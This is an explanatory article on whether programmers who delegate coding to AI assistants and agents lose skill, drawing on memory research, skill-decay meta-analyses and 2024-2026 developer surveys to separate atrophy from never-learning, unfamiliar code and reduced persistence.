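# Skill atrophy among programmers who delegate work to language models

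## What does it mean for a programmer's skill to atrophy?

Skill atrophy is the decline of an ability that a person has stopped using. Programmers have applied the phrase to themselves since they began handing their work to assistants, which are tools built on large language models that answer questions about code, write it or edit it. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, developers said they could feel themselves getting worse at their jobs. The worry is about unaided ability, meaning how well someone programs without an assistant. According to *Agents That Teach* (2026), a paper on building instruction into coding tools, an unpractised ability deteriorates gradually, for reasons explained by the theory of memory.

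Tools that help programmers type code are older than language models. Microsoft's IntelliSense, which completed the names of variables and functions, appeared in 1997, and early studies of such tools found that they mainly saved programmers from looking things up, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). Around 2018 TabNine, and later GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions. From late 2022 programmers could ask ChatGPT for code in plain language, and coding agents followed, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). A coding agent takes a described task, reads the system's source code, plans a change, edits the files, runs commands and tests, and revises its work when something fails. At the more autonomous settings, the programmer looks only at the finished result.

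By late 2026, programmers ordinarily delegated work to language models. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a company that sells programming tools, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported that agents drafted 17% of pull requests (proposed changes that other people can review before they join the shared code) on the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Some programmers have stopped writing code by hand. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Spotify's co-chief executive said in February 2026 that the company's best developers had not written a line since December.

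### The skills in question

A tool that completes a line spares its user a little recall. An agent that takes over a whole task can displace nearly everything a programmer does, so it helps to have the parts of the job laid out separately:

- Recall of syntax and library calls: typing the line that opens a file in Python without looking it up.
- Writing code: turning "show the newest orders first" into a working function.
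- Reading code: following a colleague's function and predicting what it returns when the list is empty.
- Debugging: tracing a wrong invoice total back to the line that rounds too early.
- Testing: suspecting that 29 February will break a date calculation, and writing a check for it.
- Decomposition: splitting "let customers pay in instalments" into a payment schedule, a database change, a reminder email and a rule for missed payments.
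- Design: deciding whether two services should share a database.
- Knowledge of one's own system: remembering that the nightly billing job fails if it starts before the exchange rates arrive.

Researchers divide the work in much the same way. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), for instance, compares what engineers do with and without AI across activities such as design, decomposition, debugging and reading documentation. The parts depend on one another. Debugging requires reading and goes much faster for someone who knows the system, so a programmer may fail at debugging because of a weakness in either of those. Unlike the other parts, knowledge of one's own system loses most of its value when a programmer changes employers, though the programmer is no less skilled.

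### Four explanations of one failure

On 29 September 2026, services run by Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, began returning errors at 14:00 UTC, and most had recovered by 14:59, according to the company's incident report, Claude Status' *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2026). Suppose a programmer had that hour to repair an online shop that was charging some customers twice, and that she worked alone and didn't find the fault in time. Her colleagues might say that her skills have atrophied, but we would need to know more about her than this one failure to judge whether they are right.

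She may have lost a skill she once had, which is atrophy in the strict sense. Five years ago she regularly found faults like this one, and since then she has pasted every error message into an assistant. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about training doctors, describes how repeated delegation wears away a skill even though each act of delegation can be reasonable and even efficient. If this is what happened to her, she would also fail to find an equally hard fault in a small program she had been given time to study, and a record of her earlier work would show her finding such faults.

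A programmer who entered the trade in 2023 and has always had an assistant to find her bugs may never have learned to find them herself. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that researchers call this "never-skilling", and contrasts it with the expert who stops practising and gets worse. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) suggests one way it happens. In interviews with eight people about to enter software engineering in South Korea and six senior engineers, the researchers found that seniors now use AI for the minor fixes and routine jobs on which juniors used to learn. The mechanism is plausible, but a sample of fourteen people from the researchers' own networks cannot show how common it is. A programmer who never learned a skill needs to be taught it, because she has no old skill to recover.

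Writers on the subject often confuse losing a skill with never having acquired it. *Agents That Teach* defines atrophy as the deterioration of unpractised abilities, but it cites as evidence of erosion a randomised trial by Anthropic researchers in which programmers learned a library that was new to all of them, so they had no earlier command of it to lose.

A third possibility is that her general skill is intact but she does not know this particular code. An agent wrote the payment module last month, and she approved it after a glance. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, isolated something close to this. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one short Java task by hand and another with a chat assistant, then planted errors in each participant's code and asked them to find the errors. On average, participants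 finished the search 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Each person worked under both conditions in one session, so the difference must come from what they knew about each piece of code, not from a loss of general ability. Each task was only a single method, and the gap might be wider or otherwise different in a system of realistic size.

Oertel and her co-authors use "individual cognitive debt" for this shortfall, in which a programmer understands a system too little for the task at hand. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a whole team's loss of shared understanding, and some education researchers use it for declining mental engagement, which is nearer to atrophy. The gap is easy to miss. Practitioners whose accounts appear in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) noticed it only when they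 had to change the code or deal with an incident. Some teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) respond to a bug in code they do not understand by handing it back to the agent, which does not help in an outage. In this case, the programmer at the online shop would need an afternoon with the payment module rather than months of debugging practice.

Finally, she may have given up after ten minutes because the work was slow and disagreeable, and waited for the service to come back. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested for this with fraction problems. In their first experiment, one group solved 12 problems with an AI assistant available and a comparison group solved the same 12 alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems, with no penalty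 for skipping or for wrong answers. The group that had lost the assistant skipped 20% of these problems, and the comparison group skipped 11%. In an experiment on reading comprehension, the skip rates were 8% and 1%. In a second experiment with fractions, they were 10% and 7%, a smaller difference that could easily have been chance.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough for anyone to forget how to subtract fractions. Instead, people's expectations about effort seem to have changed. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so their study doesn't show whether the reluctance lasts until the next day. None of the tasks involved code.

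Real cases mix these explanations. A programmer with 12 years' experience who sells an AI coding tool wrote on his blog, nmn.gl, about an outage in early 2025 that left him alone with an error from Amazon's cloud service. He concluded that he had become worse at his craft. But he wrote that he "didn't want to figure it out without AI's help", which describes unwillingness. He also wrote that he had stopped reading documentation and error messages, which establishes disuse. He never describes trying and failing at something he could once do. He may still be right about himself, but he had no earlier measurement to check against.

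### Deskilling

Deskilling, the older word in this area, is confusing because it has two meanings. Harry Braverman, an American writer on labour, made the word prominent in the 1970s with an account of how managers redesign jobs. They separate planning from execution and break skilled work into simple steps so that they can hire cheaper, less skilled people. In this sense, deskilling reduces the skill that a job demands. A research project at Syracuse University uses this sense, defining deskilling as people with less skill doing the job. *AI as Teammate* uses the word for the atrophy of a skill that a learner previously had. Yu and Moon cite Braverman for "the erosion of human expertise", which could mean either.

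Atrophy is a loss of skill in a person, and it can happen separately from the deskilling of a job. If a firm replaces its senior engineers with beginners who supervise agents, it has deskilled the work, but the engineers it dismissed can still debug as well as before. A programmer can also slowly lose the ability to do a job unaided while the job stays as demanding as ever. Establishing atrophy therefore requires testing the programmer.

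### What counts as evidence of atrophy

A test of whether a programmer's skill has atrophied needs a measured baseline, a period of disuse, an unaided retest and a comparison group, each of which rules out a different mistake.

Without a baseline, a poor test result can't show whether a programmer has lost a skill or never had it. In medicine, a trainee's earlier assessments may already record the competence that later disappears. Programmers seldom take such tests once they have a job, and it is too late to get a baseline for most of those who now use agents.

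The period of disuse must involve the skill being measured and last long enough for that skill to fade. If a programmer delegates the writing of code but still debugs every day, her results can't show what happens to people who stop debugging. The second experiment by Liu and colleagues met the other requirements, with a pretest, an unaided test and a comparison group, but nobody in it went without practice for more than a few minutes.

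The retest has to measure how well the programmer works without the assistant. Comparing her work with and without it on the same day would not show atrophy. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls that difference the tool-removal cost and notes that it measures what the tool contributes now. A carpenter is slower without a power saw even on the first day she owns one, before she could have lost any skill. Trattner, who writes about AI-assisted fact-checking, also recommends testing after a delay, using new items, and stating which other aids are allowed. A test for programmers should therefore state whether they may search the web, and the rule should be the same both times. The other explanations of the outage suggest two further precautions. Both tests should use unfamiliar code of equal difficulty, so that knowledge of one system is not mistaken for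 skill, and people should have some reason to keep trying.

The comparison group is similar programmers who kept practising over the same months. Without it, a drop in scores could reflect a harder test or some other change in the programmers. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Trattner notes that a before-and-after comparison like this does not separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Random assignment is better still, because programmers who choose to delegate everything may differ from those who do not. Nine in ten developers use agents every week, so researchers will probably have to create a comparison group by asking some people to abstain.

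Employers could measure skill loss themselves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of how firms should invest in skill, proposes that firms set aside some tasks for workers to do without AI and measure the same workers repeatedly to estimate how fast their skill erodes. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found that, as of July 2026, the evidence for lost skill in software engineering consisted of industry usage data and self-report.

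Researchers who compare two groups usually report an effect size as well as the raw scores. The most common is Cohen's d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (roughly how far a typical score lies from the average). In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, the people who had lost their AI assistant solved 57% of the final problems on average, and the comparison group solved 74%. The standard deviation was about 38 percentage points, so d was −17 divided by 38, or −0.45. The minus sign means that the AI group did worse. If the standard deviation had been only 17 points, the same gap would have given a d of −1, because the two groups' scores would have overlapped much less. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

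The way the first experiment excluded participants could have biased its effect size. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the assistant could help a weak participant solve three. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on an unaided pretest that everyone took, and they also gave the comparison group a sidebar that was later removed. The AI group averaged 71% and the comparison group 77%, and d shrank to −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03).

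## Why does a skill fade when it is not used?

The programmer who can no longer find faults like the double charge after five years of delegation has probably kept much of what she knew, and has mainly lost the ability to recall it when she needs it.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of disuse" in 1914, according to the encyclopedia article *Interference and Forgetting*. It held that a memory fades unless the person keeps returning to it. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, revised the idea in 1992 by proposing that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something and how firmly it connects to other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can bring it to mind right now, given the cues around them.

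A memory's storage strength and retrieval strength can differ. A function name that a programmer read ten minutes ago has high retrieval strength but little storage strength, so she can type it now but will have forgotten it within days. If she typed a command every day for five years and has not used it since, it has high storage strength and low retrieval strength. She may not be able to recall it on her own, but a glance at it on a colleague's screen brings it back.

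On the Bjorks' account, practice raises both strengths. When practice stops, storage strength stays the same but retrieval strength falls, more slowly for things with high storage strength. At some point the programmer cannot recall something that is still in her memory. Psychologists have had evidence of such failures since 1966, when Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone gave people cues while they recalled items from lists sorted into categories. Bjork, Bjork and Caughey (2007) explain in *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process* that the experiment showed that what people recall is not a precise measure of what they have stored.

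In the 1992 chapter, the Bjorks wrote that people lose access to a memory because they learn and practise other things, which compete with it, so time itself may not cause the loss. The researcher Andy Matuschak quotes the passage in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition* and notes that the chapter offers no empirical support for the claim. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) later provided some, reporting that recalling one item makes it easier to recall again but can make other items that share the same cue harder to recall.

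If time alone made a skill harder to recall, a programmer would lose about as much skill in a year of parental leave as in a year of delegation. If competing responses make it harder to recall, she should lose more in the year of delegation. An error message that used to prompt her to check the last change to the code now prompts her to open the assistant, and she strengthens that response every day.

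### Relearning savings

A person who has lost access to a skill usually regains it faster than they first learned it. The time saved is called the relearning saving. If a programmer needed 20 hours to learn a query language and needs 5 hours to recover it after a long break, the saving is 75% of the original time.

Early researchers measured how their own skills faded. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes how Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. Another experimenter learned to type over five months, then tested how fast he could relearn after 25 years without practice and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. In these studies, people typically started below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it.

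The saying that a skill comes back like riding a bicycle is about relearning, as Tatel points out. An adult who has not cycled for years wobbles at first but soon rides smoothly. The wobble is harmless on a quiet street, but a similar period of difficulty would matter to a programmer during an hour-long outage, when she may need her debugging skill in the first ten minutes.

### A formula for disuse

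ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, puts numbers on this process. It assigns each remembered fact a base-level activation, B, which rises with use and falls with delay. Anderson, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, gives the equation:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Here n is the number of times the person has used the fact, and t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use, from first to last. The decay rate, d, determines how quickly the effect of each use wears off, and modellers normally set it to 0.5. The natural logarithm, ln, compresses the total. With d at 0.5, each use adds one divided by the square root of its age. With age in days, a use from yesterday adds 1, one from four days ago adds 0.5, and one from 100 days ago adds 0.1.

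Suppose a programmer types a particular database command from memory once a day for 100 days. We measure B one day after the last use and again a year later. During that year, she either never types the command or types it twelve times, 30 days apart, with the last time 30 days before the second measurement.

| When we measure | Sum inside the logarithm | B | Time to recall, relative to the end of practice |
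|---|---|---|---|
| End of practice | 18.59 | 2.92 | 1.0 |
| After 30 idle days | 11.80 | 2.47 | 1.6 |
| After an idle year | 4.91 | 1.59 | 3.8 |
| After a year of monthly use | 5.94 | 1.78 | 3.1 |

The last column comes from another of the model's equations, in which a fact takes less time to recall as its activation grows. About a third of the year's fall in B happens in the first month. The 12 monthly uses add 1.02 to the sum, which is surprisingly large for so few uses, given that the 100 older uses together add 4.91.

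Even the small gap between 1.59 and 1.78 affects recall, because a person recalls a fact only when its activation, plus some random noise, exceeds a threshold. The threshold differs between applications of the model. With an illustrative threshold of 1.5 and the typical amount of noise, the programmer would recall the command 97% of the time at the end of practice, 56% after the idle year and 67% after the year of monthly use.

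Relearning savings also follow from the equation. After the idle year, 60 days of daily use would bring B back to 2.92, compared with 100 days the first time. The 40% saving comes from the old uses, which still contribute to B.

The formula is only a rough guide for a skill such as design. Deciding whether two services should share a database draws on hundreds of facts and remembered cases, each with its own history of use, and a programmer who no longer designs anything may refresh some of them by reading other people's plans. B also leaves out cues in the current task. In the full model, these cues add to a fact's activation, which is why the command comes back when the programmer sees a colleague's screen.

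A deeper problem is that the equation for B describes the forgetting of facts, while a good deal of programming skill consists of rules for acting, such as "if the total is wrong, check the rounding". ACT-R treats facts and rules separately. It selects rules by their utility, which depends on how likely each rule is to achieve the goal and how much time it takes. Anderson estimates that likelihood from the rule's past successes and failures, and the estimate does not change while the rule is not used.

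### How much do people lose?

The best-known attempt to measure skill loss across many tasks is a meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly (1998). They pooled 189 data points from 53 articles in which researchers had tested people before and after a period without practice. Tatel reproduces their results for 178 of the data points. The effect sizes below compare performance after the gap with performance at the end of training, so a negative value means people got worse.

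| Time without practice | Data points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and his co-authors concluded that people lose more the longer they go without practice, with a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and the effect size. Elsewhere in his dissertation, Tatel gives their effect size for gaps of more than a year as −1.40. But the decline in the table is uneven. People who stopped for one to two weeks apparently lost more than twice as much as people who stopped for one to three months. The rows cover different people doing different tasks, not one group followed over time. Some of the studies had people memorise nonsense syllables,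 which they would not be expected to remember for two weeks. Half of the data points come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year, the range that matters most to a programmer who has delegated her debugging since 2024.

In the meta-analysis, performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which depend on problem-solving and decisions, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.02 and speed by only 0.33. Laboratory and natural tasks hardly differed, at 0.98 and 0.93. People lost more skill on continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, than on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as stripping a rifle. Earlier reviewers had found the reverse, and Arthur and his co-authors suspected that they got a different result only because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also cognitive.

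Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, examined only workplace-relevant training and found a much smaller overall loss, −0.38, across 111 effects. For gaps longer than a day, losses ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. Performance declined most on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and minimal physical ones. People generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, which is encouraging for programmers. In the later published version of the analysis, performance declined by 0.50 on tasks with few distinct steps and by 0.26 on tasks with many. But when tasks required people to coordinate and time their actions closely, performance declined more on the more demanding ones.

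Tatel had data on far more long gaps, but he included only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube or putting a golf ball. He estimated that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations for every month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. At that rate, accuracy drops by a full standard deviation after 9 to 12 months, which would put an average trainee at about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, found the same monthly rates. It estimated that people lose half of what they gained in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of what they gained in speed after about 13. The review and Tatel's dissertation both drew on 457 reports, so the review is hardly independent confirmation.

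These figures could mislead in either direction. Most of the participants had only just finished training, and few trainees practise until a skill becomes automatic. A programmer with ten years' experience has much more storage strength, so her skill should decline more slowly. An older meta-analysis found that practising beyond the point of proficiency improves retention, with an effect size of 0.63. Arthur and his co-authors found little sign of this, but 87% of the studies they analysed did not report enough about the original training to tell.

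Researchers may have underestimated how much skill people lose, because a retention test often has several trials and people relearn as they go. If a golfer misses the first putt by two feet and sinks the next nine, the miss barely affects the average score. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 comparisons, people scored better after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer.

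Accuracy declined more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, when participants had occasional chances to use the skill during the gap. The evidence was too weak to establish the same pattern for speed. The accuracy result agrees with the ACT-R example, although neither provides much evidence about the best practice schedule.

### How developers forget their own code

*Do You Remember This Source Code?* (Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, 2018) studied how developers forget particular files. Of the 722 developers invited from ten open-source projects on GitHub, 60 gave usable answers. Each developer named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated how well they knew it from 1 (barely its purpose) to 9 (its purpose, usage and structure). The researchers then used the project's records to find when the developer had last changed the file, on how many days they had changed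 it, and how much of its current code they had written.

They fitted a forgetting curve that dates from 1885, when the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published his work on memory:

R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of the knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the last edit, and s is the memory strength, which is larger for people who forget more slowly. Among the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day, the median s was 65. A developer with that memory strength would have half of their knowledge left after about 45 days and 37% after 65. Across all the developers, the median guess for how long it takes to forget half of a file was 30 days, and the average was 40.

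Developers tended to be more familiar with files they had edited on more days (a correlation of 0.67) and files in which they had written a larger share of the code (0.55). One developer who had edited a file on 11 different days still rated their familiarity with it at 8 out of 9 in the survey, 299 days after last touching it. With a memory strength of 65, the forgetting curve would have predicted 1% retention.

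How closely developers said they tracked other people's changes to their files had almost no correlation with their familiarity with the code (0.04). This casts some doubt on whether developers can keep up with a coding agent by following its changes. The result isn't decisive, because Krüger and colleagues suspect that some developers took "tracking" to mean reading notifications, while others took it to mean studying the code.

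The developers in the study rated their own knowledge and took no test. Each did so only once, so the curve comes from comparing people who had been away from different files for different lengths of time. Developers may also edit a file more often because they understand it, which would produce the same correlation. The ratings cover knowledge of particular files, not general skill.

### Why solving a problem teaches more than reading the solution

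Delegation removes two things at once. The programmer stops retrieving what she knows, and she stops generating answers that she would have learned from.

People tend to remember an answer better when they produce it than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. The related testing effect is the finding that people usually learn more by retrieving something from memory than by other methods such as studying it again. Rickard and Pan (2017) propose in *A dual memory theory of the testing effect* that studying an answer and retrieving it leave separate memories. If they are right, a programmer who tries to write a date calculation and then compares it with the documentation has two memories to draw on next time, while one who reads and accepts the assistant's version has only one.

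Programmers also learn by fixing their own mistakes. Suppose an invoice total is wrong because a line of code rounds too early. An assistant can supply the corrected line in seconds, and the programmer may well understand it. Had she found the error herself, she might first have suspected the tax rate, then the currency conversion, and ruled out both. She would have learned which symptoms point to rounding, how to check a tax rate quickly, and that her first guess was a poor one. In ACT-R's terms, every guess she tests adds a success or a failure to the record of some rule, and those records determine which rule she tries first next time. Reading the corrected line leaves the records unchanged because it tests none of her rules.

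*Agents That Teach* uses the term "incidental learning" for what developers used to pick up while searching for a fix, including unfamiliar library functions, design choices and their alternatives. The paper offers an argument for this, but no data from users. Some of that searching probably taught developers very little. An afternoon spent on a misspelt configuration setting is mostly wasted, and a beginner who never finds the fault has no answer to remember.

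Programmers who use an assistant are badly placed to notice whether they are learning. *Science Behind Learning* (Bjork and Bjork, 2024) stresses that people can improve substantially during practice without learning much that lasts, and that anyone who takes current performance as a measure of learning will misjudge it. A programmer whose code works with an assistant's help will find out whether she learned anything only when she has to do something similar without it.

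### What should fade first?

General findings about memory and skill let us predict how well a programmer will retain each of her skills if she stops using it, but most of these findings come from tasks other than programming. Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they have flown with automation for decades.

| Skill | While she does not use it | When she takes it up again |
|---|---|---|
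| Knowledge of her own system | Fades fast, within months | Returns quickly, if the code has not changed |
| Recall of syntax and library calls | Fades fast | Returns very quickly |
| Testing | Fades fairly fast | Returns quickly with reminders |
| Debugging | Fades fairly fast | Returns at a moderate pace |
| Writing code | Fades moderately | Returns quickly |
| Reading code | Fades slowly | Returns quickly |
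| Decomposition | Fades slowly | Returns slowly |
| Design | Fades slowly | Returns slowly |

Syntax fades fast because it consists of single, rather arbitrary facts, the kind of memory that the ACT-R equation describes best. One look at the documentation restores most of it. A programmer's knowledge of a system should fade at least as quickly if she worked on it only once or twice. How easily she relearns it depends on what has happened to the system in the meantime. If an agent has rewritten the payment module, she won't learn it any faster than she did the first time, because the code is new to her.

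Writing code combines many small routines that an experienced programmer has repeated thousands of times, so after a break she should be slow and clumsy for some days and then recover. She has practiced reading code for just as long, and reading has another advantage because the code on the screen provides cues.

Testing and debugging are more vulnerable to disuse. To write a check for 29 February, a programmer has to think of leap years when nothing on the screen mentions them, and disuse first damages this kind of recall without a cue. A list of past failures would supply the cue. Debugging is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, and Arthur and his co-authors found larger losses both in cognitive tasks and in tasks that depend on accuracy. It is also the skill that assistants replace most directly, since an error message is what usually prompts a programmer to ask one for help. Her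 recovery of the skill would depend on how often she meets real faults to practise on, which she cannot produce on demand.

Design and decomposition should fade slowly, because Wang found that complex tasks are retained better and because both skills depend on broad knowledge that other work keeps in use. A programmer who tells an agent what to build is often still breaking the problem down herself. If she does lose these skills, she should be slow to recover them, because it can take months to find out that a design was bad. Krüger and colleagues cite some evidence against slow fading, an analysis of software projects by Kang and Hahn (2009) that found forgetting only in knowledge of methods and not in knowledge of particular technologies. If that holds for individual programmers, the order in the table is partly wrong, and the skills that seem safest need more practice than syntax, whose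 loss programmers readily notice.

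## Which skills do working programmers use less, and do they report getting worse?

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards asked programmers what they do differently with AI. Between June and September 2026, respondents rated 26 statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The main analysis covers 48 people: 33 software engineers, nine students, and six researchers or teachers.

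The two ratings differed significantly for 12 of the 26 statements. The table gives the average ratings for some of those 12, and its last four rows give the averages for activities that hardly changed.

| Activity | Without AI | With AI | People who rated it lower / the same / higher with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 | 34 / 11 / 3 |
| Stepping through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 | 29 / 16 / 3 |
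| Having control over design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 | 30 / 15 / 3 |
| Talking through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 | 26 / 19 / 3 |
| Reviewing other developers' pull requests | 3.92 | 3.25 | 18 / 30 / 0 |
| Breaking a large problem into smaller parts | 4.23 | 3.67 | 21 / 21 / 6 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 | 14 / 23 / 11 |
| Restructuring existing code | 3.92 | 4.04 | 11 / 20 / 17 |
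| Writing unit tests by hand | 3.40 | 3.48 | 15 / 16 / 17 |
| Writing large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 | 16 / 12 / 20 |

Searching for information changed the most. Searching less probably doesn't reduce programmers' practice at recall by much, since looking up a function doesn't involve recalling it either. But they miss the other things they used to learn while searching.

A debugger pauses a running program so that the programmer can inspect it line by line. Respondents use debuggers much less with AI, but they may not be debugging much less. Mali and colleagues cite an earlier study by Beller and colleagues, which found that programmers used debuggers less than expected even before assistants were common. Many find faults by printing values or rereading the code.

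The rating for decomposition fell by only about half a point, and 21 people reported no change, which fits the idea that instructing an agent still requires some decomposition. Control over design, which had the survey's highest rating for unaided work, fell further. Although control is different from skill, a programmer who lets an agent choose a system's structure makes fewer design decisions and has fewer chances to learn from their consequences.

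The respondents compared two ways of working but did not say how much of their week they spend on each. Someone who programs without AI every Friday still gets regular practice, even if she uses AI on the other days.

Experienced programmers reported larger differences. The 34 people with at least five years' experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower than programming without it, averaged over all 26 statements with scores for the negative ones reversed. The difference was 0.10 points among the 14 people with less experience. Twelve of those 14 had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had few old habits to give up.

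If the ratings are accurate, the people with the most skill to lose have changed their practice the most. But Mali and colleagues chose this comparison after collecting the data, and opinions about AI may explain some of the gap. Another nine respondents, who had never programmed with AI, rated it 1.27 points lower than unaided programming. They had no change in practice to report, so their ratings can only reflect their expectations.

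### Why do writing code and fixing bugs appear unchanged?

Programmers surveyed in summer 2026 agreed slightly more strongly that they write large blocks of original code from scratch when they use AI than when they don't. This is odd, given how many of GitHub's pull requests agents were drafting by that September. The average difference was near zero, but 20 people gave a higher rating with AI and 16 gave a lower one.

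Some respondents probably counted the assistant's work as their own. A programmer who describes a feature, receives 300 lines of code and approves them may well feel that she wrote them. Another survey statement, about solving hard problems "independently without any interaction with other humans", allows respondents to count problems they solved with an assistant's help. They rated it slightly higher with AI (4.06) than without (3.85).

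The nine people who had never used AI expected to write much less original code with it (a fall of 1.67 points) and to find and fix far fewer bugs (a fall of 1.78). They seem to have read the statements differently from the AI users, perhaps thinking of their own labour while the AI users thought of what got done. Or they may have been wrong about what working with AI is like.

Mali and colleagues interpret the answers more literally and suggest that developers may still fix bugs about as much as before but use the debugger less. They also acknowledge that a rating could reflect how often people do something, whether it applies to them, or whether they like it. They did not define "programming with AI", so one respondent may have been thinking of line completion, where the programmer still writes most of the code, and another of an autonomous agent.

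Their statistical tests ruled out an average change of more than half a point in either direction for fixing bugs, but not for writing code. It's therefore unclear from the survey whether people write code more, less or about as much as before.

Engineers are less likely to count an assistant's work as their own when asked how much time they spend on a task. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when using an assistant. In the second of two questionnaires, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. This is compatible with the survey discussed above if engineers now spend less time producing code that they still regard as theirs.

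### From creating code to checking it

Vella and Blincoe ran their questionnaires in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both. Their scale ran from 1 (much less time than without an assistant) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). The table covers the 88 people in the task analysis.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
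| Restructuring code | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |

None of the six changes was statistically significant on its own. Vella and Blincoe then compared the average for the three creative tasks (designing, writing and restructuring) with the average for the three verification tasks (reviewing, testing and debugging). The gap in favour of verification grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points, a statistically significant increase.

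Engineers reported that assistants had cut the time they spent creating code but had barely changed the time they spent checking it. In April 2025, the average rating for verification time was 2.92, still just below "about the same".

The questionnaire may also have missed some checking. In their written answers, engineers described directing the assistant, judging its suggestions and correcting its mistakes, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work". An engineer who glances at a suggestion and rejects it has reviewed code but may not think of it as code review.

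Logged behaviour provides some support. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis by Xu and colleagues of open-source projects before and after GitHub Copilot arrived. Afterwards, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code.

The 2026 survey seems to contradict this, because 18 people reported reviewing fewer of other developers' pull requests with AI and nobody reported reviewing more. But engineers may be reading more generated code and less of their colleagues' code, in which case they still practise reading but see fewer of their colleagues' ideas.

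Vella and Blincoe collected their data before coding agents were widely used. In April 2025, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were still the most common tools, each used by 58% of respondents. The time engineers spend writing code has probably fallen further since then. Vella and Blincoe also asked respondents how assistants affected their skill development and confidence, but the paper does not include the answers.

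### Do programmers say they are getting worse?

Many working programmers report getting worse. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, 93.4% of whom used AI several times a day. When asked which problems they had experienced with AI-generated code, 64.2% selected skill degradation or reduced problem-solving. The same share said that AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies.

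Each figure corresponds to 88 of the 137 people, so at least 39 must have given both answers. Both can be true of the same person, since a developer can learn a new framework from an assistant in the same month that she stops debugging by hand.

The 64.2% may also include people who had seen the problem only in their colleagues. One respondent said that hands-on problem-solving had declined among team members who relied on AI. Jahan and colleagues did hear a first-hand account in their 20 interviews, from a developer who said "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot". They point out that such answers do not establish a measurable change in ability.

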